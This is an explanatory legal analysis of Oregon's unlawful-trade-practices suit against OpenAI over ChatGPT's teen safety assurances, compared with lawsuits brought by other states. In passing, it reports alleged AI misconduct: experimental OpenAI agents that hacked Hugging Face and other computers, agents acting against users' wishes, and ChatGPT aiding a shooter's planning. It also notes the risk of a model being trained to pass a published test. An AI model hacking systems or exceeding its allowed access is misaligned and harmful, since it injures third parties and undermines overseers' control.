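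*ORS 646.642* sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 for each wilful violation, according to Public.Law's copy of the statute, which is current through early 2026. The court chooses the amount, and there is no minimum.

At the maximum of $25,000 per violation, it would take 81,400 violations to reach $2.035 billion. This calculation does not show how Oregon arrived at its figure. The state is requesting penalties separately from the $2.035 billion.

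ORS 646.642 does not say how to count violations when a company publishes the same statement to many people for months. The table below illustrates why this matters, using invented numbers of statements and accounts. It does not show Oregon's method. The 92 days run from the launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 to the day Oregon sued, counting both dates.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Total at $25,000 each | Total at $1,000 each |
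|---|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 10 | $250,000 | $10,000 |
| Each day the statements were online | 92 | $2.3 million | $92,000 |
| Each teenager's account | 50,000 | $1.25 billion | $50 million |
| Each account on each day | 4.6 million | $115 billion | $4.6 billion |

OpenAI would want the court to count statements. It could argue that the UTPA forbids making a false representation and that publishing a web page is only one representation, however many people read it.

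Oregon could answer that every person who receives a false assurance is a separate victim. California's Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a consumer-law case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales. It counted the people to whom the company made misrepresentations, not each misrepresentation in a sales pitch. An Oregon court could find this persuasive but would not have to follow it. The cases also differ because a salesperson speaks to each customer, while many people who open a ChatGPT account may never see OpenAI's safety pages. OpenAI's records of visits to those pages from Oregon might give a better count than the number of accounts.

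The count also depends on which assurance was false. If OpenAI misrepresented only its alerts to parents, the court might count just the linked accounts. If 2,000 of the 50,000 hypothetical accounts were linked, the maximum would fall from $1.25 billion to $50 million.

Timing could reduce the total further, because penalties apply only to wilful violations. If the court found the violations wilful only from 7 October, when Common Sense Media published its test results, a daily count would cover 42 days instead of 92, and the maximum would be $1.05 million.

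Even if the court finds many violations, the total penalty could be small, because the judge can set a small amount for each one. A court is unlikely to order anything close to $115 billion, and the constitutional limits on excessive fines would be an obstacle. The state also takes some risk by suing for penalties, because the court may award attorney fees to whichever side wins.

### Changing the assurances or changing ChatGPT

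According to Megaw, Oregon wants the court to order:

- stronger age checks
- protection against harmful interactions
- clearer information about risks such as emotional dependence, self-harm, disordered eating and violence
- parental controls and safety alerts that work as promised

If OpenAI promised parents an alert that does not work, it could end the deception by repairing the alert or by withdrawing the promise, and withdrawing the promise would not make ChatGPT any safer. A court that found only misrepresentation might therefore limit its order to what OpenAI tells the public.

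Oregon would have a stronger case for changes to the product if it also proved unconscionable conduct, because the unlawful practice would then be how OpenAI treats children. It could also cite ORS 646.636, which allows orders needed to make sure unlawful practices stop. The state might argue that OpenAI has corrected its wording before and new problems followed. A judge may still hesitate to design a chatbot's safeguards.

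### How a court could check compliance

An order requiring OpenAI only to make its age checks "stronger" would be hard to enforce, because almost any improvement would satisfy it. A court could instead require a particular method, such as an identity check, or a particular result, such as moving any account whose user says they are 13 to the teen version within a day.

An independent tester could check this by opening 100 accounts with adult birth dates and mentioning the younger age in each. If all 100 switched in time, the true failure rate would probably be below 3 percent. It would be harder to check how well OpenAI identifies children who never mention their age. The tester would need volunteers whose ages it had confirmed, and some would have to be adults, because OpenAI could identify every child by treating all users as children.

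For harmful conversations, the court would have to accept some failures, because OpenAI cannot guarantee every reply. The court could measure those failures with the 201 crisis prompts from the Common Sense tests. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT offered a crisis or medical resource in response to about 149 of them. It would have to offer one for at least 191 to meet Common Sense's 95 percent standard for the gravest dangers.

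Even then, a model that offered a resource 95 percent of the time in the long run would by chance fall short of 191 in about four of every ten such tests. The court would need a larger test or a margin for error. It would also need new prompts each time, because OpenAI could train ChatGPT to handle a published set. Whenever OpenAI replaced the underlying model, the court would have to repeat the test. Counting resources also misses much of what makes a reply dangerous. A chatbot could give a hotline number and then help a teenager hide an eating disorder, so clinicians would have to read some of the conversations.

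Warnings are the easiest of the four demands to check. A judge can see whether OpenAI displays the required words when someone opens an account or a parent links one. The state could test whether the warning is clear by showing the page to a sample of parents and asking what they think ChatGPT will do if their child mentions suicide. But parents may click past the page without reading it.

Oregon demands that parental controls and alerts work as promised, but OpenAI writes those promises, so it would set the standard unless the court does. OpenAI's help page now warns of the delay in alerts on newly linked accounts, so a missing alert in the first few hours can match the current description. The page also describes Study Hours accurately, although a teenager can easily get around that feature.

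A more useful order would set one deadline for alerts to become active and another for OpenAI to send an alert after an explicit disclosure. Testers could measure both times on new accounts. For real conversations, the court would need OpenAI's logs, which could show when its system flagged a message, when a reviewer read it and when the alert went out. A court-appointed monitor could examine the logs without making teenagers' conversations public.

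If OpenAI wilfully broke the injunction, the court could impose a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. Under ORS 646.642, the court that issues an injunction keeps authority over the case, so the attorney general could return to the same court instead of filing a new suit. Unless the order said how to count violations, the two sides could again argue over the number. For example, they might disagree over whether a software fault that stopped 500 alerts in a night was one violation or 500.

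### Oregon's chatbot law

Oregon has already passed a law with some of the protections that Rayfield wants. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) regulates "artificial intelligence companions". Only two legislators voted against it, according to JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). Governor Tina Kotek signed it on 31 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*. Washington's chatbot law takes effect the same day, a year after California's did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

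SB 1546 was therefore not in force when Oregon sued, so OpenAI could not yet have violated it. But it will probably apply long before any trial, and its requirements differ considerably from the orders Oregon is requesting.

| Subject | Oregon's demand in the lawsuit | What SB 1546 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Stronger age checks | No age check, but extra duties if the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor |
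| Dangerous conversations | Protection against harmful interactions | A method of detecting suicidal or self-harm intent, a referral to a crisis line, and measures against encouraging either |
| Information | Clearer warnings about several risks | Notices that the user is talking to AI, and a published crisis protocol |
| Parents | Controls and alerts that work as promised | Nothing |

Some of the law's rules are more specific than Oregon's demands. When a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot must give them the contact details and a link for the national 988 crisis line. For users under 25, it may offer a youth support line instead. The company must also have a further response, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing such thoughts.

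For minors, the company must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence, or from making a user feel guilty for wanting to leave. Oregon's lawsuit includes eating disorders and violence against others, which do not appear in the law.

ChatGPT might not comply with some of these rules. In the Common Sense tests after the teen version launched, some of its responses to the suicide and self-harm prompts did not name a hotline. Testers who split three-hour sessions among several chats also received no break reminder, and the law does not limit its three hours to a single chat. A user who says they are 13 would probably give OpenAI immediate reason to believe they are a minor, whatever its age-prediction system later decides.

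But the law may not cover ChatGPT. It applies to AI companions, which must be designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. ChatGPT can remember users and discuss their lives, but it is less clear whether it asks unprompted emotional questions. OpenAI can also say that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant. The exclusion for education and productivity software would help OpenAI little, because it covers only software that operates "solely" for such purposes. According to JD Supra, the law's undefined terms could make it apply to businesses that do not expect to be covered.

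Rayfield cannot enforce SB 1546, even if it covers ChatGPT. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* explains that the law, unlike the UTPA, allows only private suits. A person who has lost money or property or suffered some "other injury in fact" can recover actual damages or $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater, and can ask for an injunction. A family could therefore sue over a free account without showing a financial loss.

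A recovery under the law also does not relieve a company of its duties under other laws. Rayfield can therefore continue his UTPA case after 1 January, and families can sue separately under SB 1546 over what ChatGPT does from that date.

Each company the law covers must also publish a yearly count of its crisis referrals. Oregon could use OpenAI's count as evidence of how often ChatGPT responds to danger, but the law does not require the company to report how many conversations called for a referral. A count of 10,000 could mean that ChatGPT gave referrals in most of the conversations that needed one, if there were 11,000, or in at most a tenth of them, if there were 100,000.

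## OpenAI's response and its legal defences

OpenAI's public reply to Oregon largely repeats what it told other states in October. The company did not immediately respond to OPB's request for comment on the lawsuit, so OPB first quoted the October statement, in which a spokesperson promised more safeguards "such as parental controls, break reminders, and age-appropriate model protections". According to Megaw's summary, Pusateri later named the same three safeguards and the same plan to consult experts.

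Pusateri had made a similar call for industry-wide policies after California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day before Oregon did. California's suit concerned an incident in which one of OpenAI's AI systems hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI would work with the state on safety standards "for the entire industry", as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

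None of this answers Oregon's allegations. The state alleges that ChatGPT's parental controls don't work as OpenAI described them, and does not dispute that they exist. Failings at other companies would not make OpenAI's assurances true, although a judge might consider those failings when deciding how heavily to penalise one company for a common practice.

OpenAI will have to be more specific in court. As of early December, news coverage had reported no filing by the company in Oregon, so its filings in other cases are the best guide to what it will argue. Most of those cases are about ChatGPT's replies, which the plaintiffs blame for injuries and deaths. Oregon's main claim is about the assurances OpenAI gave parents, and a defence that covers ChatGPT's replies may not apply to them.

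| Defence | Has OpenAI raised it elsewhere? | Effect on the claim of false assurances | Effect on the rest of Oregon's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | Apparently, in a Florida shooting case | Little | Could limit what the court orders ChatGPT to say |
| Section 230 | No report that it has | Almost none | Weak, because ChatGPT writes its own replies |
| ChatGPT is not a product | Yes, in California and Florida | None | None, unless Oregon also claims product liability |
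| No liability for users' crimes | Yes, in Florida | None | Could reduce damages |

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech. Courts also apply it to civil lawsuits, because the threat of damages can deter speech as effectively as a fine. An AI company can argue that its chatbot's replies are speech, or that users have a right to receive them.

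Character.AI tried this defence in the first motion to dismiss filed in any of the chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Megan Garcia had sued the company in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI's lawyer compared the case to failed suits over music and video games, and cited Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", the Daily Journal reports.

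Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. According to an article in the National Law Review, she accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling came early in the case and left that question open.

TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged Conway not to dismiss the case before hearing evidence. It also argued that chatbot output should not count as speech, because no human intends to express anything through it. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Garcia and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

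OpenAI seems to have made a free-speech argument in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, replied that the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A judge who treats a missing safeguard as conduct can hold OpenAI responsible for it without deciding whether each of ChatGPT's replies is protected speech.

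Defamation cases show that companies can at least face trial over a chatbot's words. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). OpenAI won a similar case brought by the radio host Mark Walters in Georgia in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong and because the journalist who had asked about Walters did not believe the answer. The second reason would not apply to a parent who believed a safety page.

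The First Amendment gives OpenAI much less protection for its own advertising. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson* (1980), it does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. Oregon can therefore seek penalties for any false advertising claim about ChatGPT without proving the legal status of ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI could still argue that some of its statements were not commercial. Nike, an Oregon company, made that argument when an activist sued it over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court treated Nike's statements as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court took the case but left the question undecided, and the parties settled.

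By that reasoning, the launch page for ChatGPT for Teens is an easy case, because OpenAI was describing a product to its intended users. A blog post about the limits of its safety research is closer to public debate, and Altman's remarks about young people's dependence on AI are closer still. Oregon would do well to base its deception claim on product pages and use the other statements mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

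The claim of unconscionable conduct is more vulnerable. If Oregon argues that ChatGPT manipulates children by sounding like a friend, OpenAI can reply that the state wants to punish it for the chatbot's tone and opinions. Oregon would have to base the claim on design choices, such as how OpenAI trained the model or what the company did after detecting a crisis.

The First Amendment could also narrow the court order. The US Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to disclose facts about their services if the facts are uncontroversial. A court could probably require OpenAI to disclose that alerts take several hours to start working. But OpenAI could challenge a warning that ChatGPT causes emotional dependence, because researchers have not settled whether it does.

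Age checks can also stop adults from reading things they have a right to read. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. That precedent helps Oregon only in part, because the Texas law concerned material that children have no right to see, while most of what ChatGPT produces is lawful for a 13-year-old to read.

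### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, no provider of an interactive computer service can be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a forum user posts advice on how to hide an eating disorder, a reader generally cannot sue the forum as though it had written the post.

OpenAI could raise Section 230 as a defence in Oregon. Coverage of its motions in the Florida shooting cases does not mention the law, and lawyers who discuss it say AI companies may use it as a defence.

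OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT learned from text that other people wrote and produces its replies in response to a user's instructions. But Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. ChatGPT composes new sentences, and OpenAI built and trained it, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have no part in creating them. Another National Law Review article calls the defence "highly unlikely" to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now aim their claims at design features that they say fall outside Section 230.

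Social media companies have a better claim to the defence because their users write the posts, but they have still been losing. In February 2026 Judge Beth McGowen tentatively refused to dismiss California's child-addiction suit against TikTok on this ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 3–0 against Meta and TikTok, which had claimed immunity from thousands of addiction suits. Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reports that a case by state attorneys general was first in line for trial.

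Section 230 is even less relevant to Oregon's main claim, because OpenAI wrote its own safety pages. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar claim in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024). Carson Bride, a 16-year-old from Oregon, died by suicide after receiving abusive messages through Yolo, an anonymous messaging app. Yolo had told users that it would unmask and ban people who sent such messages, and his family alleged that it never did. The court held that Section 230 barred the family's product-liability claims but not its claim that Yolo had misrepresented its protections.

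That decision does not bind Oregon's state courts, though they may find it persuasive. It suggests that the state is more likely to succeed suing over a broken promise to parents than over the danger of the chatbot itself.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI has argued repeatedly that ChatGPT is not a product. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In the coordinated California suits it has called ChatGPT a "software-based service".

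The label matters in those cases because strict product liability applies only to products. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article.

Some judges now treat software as a product for some claims but not others. In Garcia's case, Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. Under that approach, a missing age check could be a product defect, but a cruel opinion could not. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge held that social media platforms were not products. She still let young users sue for negligence, so a company that wins this argument may still face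 a trial.

None of this should weaken Oregon's case, because the UTPA covers services as well as goods. If OpenAI persuaded the court that ChatGPT is a service, that would strengthen the state's position that the act applies.

Congress could settle the matter for private plaintiffs by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. The bill would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let victims sue the developers, according to Bloomberg Government. It would make little difference to a state suing over advertising.

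### Crimes committed by users

In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI argues that it is not responsible for what a user chose to do. Law360 reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. In its October motion, the company added that a chatbot company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, was a student at the university and has pleaded not guilty to murder. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Joshi alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the area around the Student Union was busiest. The attack began on a weekday shortly before lunch. She says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate.

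Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. That argument is fair for a question about lunchtime crowds, which any student might ask, but weaker if the same user also asked what makes a mass shooting attract media attention. ChatGPT reportedly discussed that subject with Ikner too. Courts usually ask whether a crime was foreseeable, and several innocent questions can together amount to a warning, so the jury would need to see the whole conversation in order.

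Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is asking for new legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. His proposal suggests that he sees current law as inadequate, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI isn't liable under existing law, because a state may want larger penalties for something that is already unlawful.

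A user's crime is no defence to a claim that OpenAI misled parents. If a company advertised that its chatbot would not help a teenager plan an attack, and the chatbot then helped one, the advertisement would be false even though the teenager was guilty.

The defence could affect the $2.035 billion. If Oregon's damages include the cost of responding to violence, OpenAI can argue that the attackers caused that cost. It could make a related argument about suicide, which courts have often treated as breaking the chain of causation. The usual reply is that suicide does not break the chain if it was the very danger the company should have guarded against.

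### The fight over which court hears the case

OpenAI has already tried to move one state's consumer-protection suit to federal court. Florida filed its complaint in Highlands County on 1 June 2026 and demanded a jury. OpenAI removed the case on 2 July, and it went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce.

OpenAI relied on one of Florida's ten counts, in which the state alleges that the company collected data from children under 13 without the notice and parental consent that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires. Florida sued under its own consumer-protection statute and cited the alleged COPPA breach as a reason OpenAI's conduct was unfair. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that the count still arose under federal law and that applying COPPA to AI raised a novel question.

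Florida called the removal "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint based the state court's jurisdiction on Florida law alone and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The alleged COPPA violation was only one of several theories, alongside allegations about safety warnings, product testing and reliability, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

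Judge Cannon sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, finding that there was no federal jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on the violation of a federal law and that "complete preemption" did not apply, Mealey's reported on 10 September (*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

A case normally arises under federal law when federal law gives the plaintiff the right to sue. *Gunn v. Minton* (2013) allows a narrow exception for a state claim that necessarily raises a disputed federal issue. The issue must matter to the federal system as a whole, and a federal court must be able to decide it without upsetting the division of work between state and federal courts. If a state can win on a theory that doesn't involve the federal issue, it has a good argument that its claim does not necessarily raise that issue.

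Complete pre-emption, which is rarer than ordinary pre-emption, applies when Congress has taken over a field so thoroughly that courts treat a state claim as a federal one, whatever the plaintiff calls it. In ordinary pre-emption, a defendant argues that federal law overrides the state's rule, and a state judge can decide that argument just as a federal judge can. Cannon's ruling therefore doesn't stop OpenAI from telling the Florida court that COPPA bars part of the state's case.

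Florida's earlier suit against Meta shows that a state suing directly under COPPA can lose the chance to try that claim in its own state. The case joined a large group of social media suits before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California. She let much of it proceed but refused to send the COPPA claim to Florida for trial, because such suits generally have to begin where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. Florida kept its case against OpenAI in Florida by using COPPA only to support a state claim.

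The removal still delayed Florida's case by about ten weeks. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that the state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, less than three weeks after the reported ruling. Such a delay may be useful to a company even if it expects to lose the argument over jurisdiction.

OpenAI also has reason to avoid a local jury. New Mexico kept its suit against Meta in state court and won a $375 million penalty from a jury, then an order for $567 million to repair the harm, Tom's Hardware reports. But OpenAI does not always prefer federal court. In a private suit over a murder-suicide, it asked a federal judge to put the case aside because a similar one was pending in state court. The judge refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

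OpenAI would have a harder time removing Oregon's suit to federal court than it had with Florida's. Press accounts of the Oregon complaint do not mention COPPA. They describe an allegation that OpenAI failed to confirm parents' consent for users aged 13 and over, whom COPPA's consent rule does not cover. If the state's own claims raise no federal issue, OpenAI could not remove the case by pleading the First Amendment or Section 230, because a federal defence does not make a case federal. A state judge in Portland would then decide those defences.

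Cannon's ruling does not bind a federal judge in Oregon, but it would make another removal on the same theory riskier. A court can order a company to pay the other side's legal costs if the company had no objectively reasonable basis for removing a case, and Florida asked for its costs on that ground. OpenAI avoided such an order when a federal judge returned Walters's defamation suit to a Georgia court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Ducks Fees As Ga. Defamation Suit Is Remanded*. But OpenAI would find it harder to call the COPPA theory reasonable after losing on it once.

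### Whether federal law overrides Oregon's suit

No federal statute or executive action in force in early December 2026 overrides a state consumer-protection suit like Oregon's. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, writes that "No law has an AI exemption" in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium would have exempted laws that apply to businesses generally, such as the UTPA, which applied to caffeinated drinks long before Oregon used it against OpenAI.

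In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law alone, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Trump also asked for draft legislation to override state AI laws, but told his advisers not to propose overriding lawful state protections for children.

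COPPA overrides state laws that impose liability inconsistent with its own rules on children's data. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that a state law is not inconsistent with COPPA if it requires the same thing. In any case, COPPA does not address whether a company may tell the parents of a 15-year-old that they will receive an alert.

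## How Oregon's case compares with the other state lawsuits

At least eleven states had sued OpenAI by early December 2026, each in its own courts and under its own laws. Florida sued first, in June. Eight more states filed on 14 October, California on 16 November and Oregon the next day. News outlets had not reported any state suing after Oregon.

Ten of the suits are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. California's is about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that attacked another company's computers while OpenAI was testing the agents. Oregon's case is the narrowest of the ten because it concentrates on children and on what OpenAI told their parents.

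| State and date (2026) | Court | Defendants | Legal claims | Harms alleged | Relief sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Highlands County Circuit Court | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices; negligence; product liability; fraud; public nuisance | Violence, suicide, addiction, cognitive decline, unreliable answers, collection of children's data | Civil penalties, damages, injunctions |
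| Arizona, 14 October | Maricopa County Superior Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Harm to children, dangerous advice, data collection, rogue agents | Penalties, safeguards |
| Arkansas, 14 October | Faulkner County Circuit Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Harm to children, dangerous advice, data collection, rogue agents | Penalties, safeguards |
| Idaho, 14 October | Ada County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Harm to children, dangerous advice, data collection, rogue agents | Penalties, safeguards |
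| Iowa, 14 October | Polk County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection, with a separate count on testing agents | Harm to children, dangerous advice, data collection, rogue agents | Penalties, safeguards |
| Kansas, 14 October | Shawnee County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Harm to children, dangerous advice, data collection, rogue agents | Penalties, safeguards |
| Montana, 14 October | Lewis and Clark County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection and state privacy law | Harm to children, dangerous advice, data collection, rogue agents | Penalties, safeguards |
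| Nebraska, 14 October | Buffalo County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Harm to children, dangerous advice, data collection, rogue agents | Penalties, safeguards |
| West Virginia, 14 October | Mason County Circuit Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Harm to children, dangerous advice, data collection, rogue agents | Penalties, safeguards |
| California, 16 November | San Francisco Superior Court | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Cyberattacks by experimental agents | Abatement, injunction, civil penalties |
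| Oregon, 17 November | Multnomah County Circuit Court | OpenAI | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Self-harm, suicide, eating disorders, emotional dependence and violence among children | At least $2.035 billion, civil penalties, injunction |

The October rows look alike because the suits are similar. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) describes all eight as consumer-protection cases, and *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, 2026) lists their demands as financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states emphasize the harms to different degrees.

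### Florida's ten claims

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, presents Florida's case as the first state-led lawsuit against the company. The complaint has ten counts, which The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* groups as four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

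Florida's trade-practice counts are the most similar to Oregon's case, but Florida has more to prove. To establish deception, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Under paragraph (e) of its own act, Oregon has to prove only that OpenAI made a false representation about ChatGPT.

To establish unfairness, Florida must prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. OpenAI could respond that millions of people find ChatGPT useful and that worried parents could have avoided the injury by linking an account. Neither argument would rebut a claim that a particular assurance was false.

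Florida may have an answer to the argument that a free account involves no sale. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI supplies ChatGPT in exchange for "both monetary payment and valuable consumer data". If an Oregon judge accepted that a teenager gives OpenAI data in exchange for ChatGPT, a free account would look much more like a sale.

The negligence and product-liability counts require proof that ChatGPT caused injuries. The Next Web calls the product-liability framing the most consequential part of the case, because much depends on whether a court treats ChatGPT as a product. Florida argues that ChatGPT was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect and that its risks outweighed its benefits. It must also address how OpenAI could have built a safer version, and it proposes a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" and with better safety testing.

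ChatGPT's warmth may draw one teenager into dependence but comfort another, so removing it could also do harm, unlike putting a guard on a saw. Oregon avoids this argument by suing over OpenAI's assurances.

Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. Because Altman lives in California, Florida must show that his own decisions were connected to the state before its courts have power over him. Oregon could try to question him under oath without making him a defendant, and OpenAI has far more money to pay a judgment than he does.

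Much of Florida's complaint is about adults. It describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and alleges that OpenAI did not disclose in them that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also cites an international study in which around 45 percent of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. This could support a claim that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability, but errors about the news are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is safe for a 13-year-old.

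Florida's case centres on a local event, the shooting at Florida State University, whereas Rayfield said no specific incident in Oregon prompted his. But Florida also uses an out-of-state suicide, that of the California teenager Adam Raine, to illustrate the danger to minors, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

Because Oregon sued later, it has better evidence about OpenAI's current promises. Florida sued eleven weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, so its original complaint cannot cover that version. The complaint does quote a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Oregon could use a statement like that if Oregon residents could see it, because "by default" suggests that teens are protected without a parent having to do anything.

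Florida's and Oregon's claims are hard to compare in dollar terms. Florida states only that it seeks more than $50,000, a threshold for suing in its circuit courts, while Oregon names a figure in the billions. Florida is also asking for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, and treble damages, which triple the compensation for a loss. Its maximum civil penalty is $10,000 per violation, compared with $25,000 in Oregon.

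### Florida's request for a temporary injunction

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would restrict OpenAI's development of new models and minors' use of ChatGPT until the judge decided the case. Reports on the later state suits, in October and November, mention no ruling on the request.

Florida judges normally grant such an order only if the plaintiff will probably win, the plaintiff would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and the order would serve the public interest. Florida appeals courts have sometimes presumed such harm when a government body is enforcing its own law. That would help Uthmeier, but he would still have to show, before a full trial, that the state is likely to win.

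Florida has a stronger argument for limits on minors' use than for limits on new models. Its evidence about children concerns the current ChatGPT, and an order could apply only to accounts in Florida. A halt to model development would affect people everywhere, and it is not among the orders requested at the end of the June complaint. To support a halt, Uthmeier can cite his allegations that OpenAI tests its models too little before release. OpenAI can reply that a new model might be safer for teenagers than the current one, so a halt would prolong the harm.

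Press accounts of Oregon's complaint mention no request for temporary relief. Rayfield therefore avoids an early test of his evidence, but if he is right about the danger, children in Oregon will go without the protections he wants until the case ends.

### The eight October suits

The eight states filed separately but worked together. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share the same counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so each state doesn't have to research the company from scratch. The overlap also lets OpenAI reuse many of its arguments across the eight cases, and an allegation that is weak in one complaint is probably weak in the others.

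The other states' main accusation resembles Oregon's. They say OpenAI claimed without good grounds that its products were safe, especially when it addressed parents. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, put that accusation in the title of her announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

The October states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about whether ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia and delusions, poor tax advice, and damage to critical thinking. They allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and Montana adds a claim under its privacy law.

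The complaints also cover agents that allegedly commit computer crimes or act against a user's wishes. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) puts this allegation in its headline alongside the harm to children. Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

A state that sues over many subjects can lose on one and still win on another, but each subject needs its own experts and documents. A judge who hears about tax advice, teenage suicide and hacking in one trial may also struggle to write an order that covers them all. Oregon's case should be easier to manage, though the state has fewer alternatives if its evidence about children is weak.

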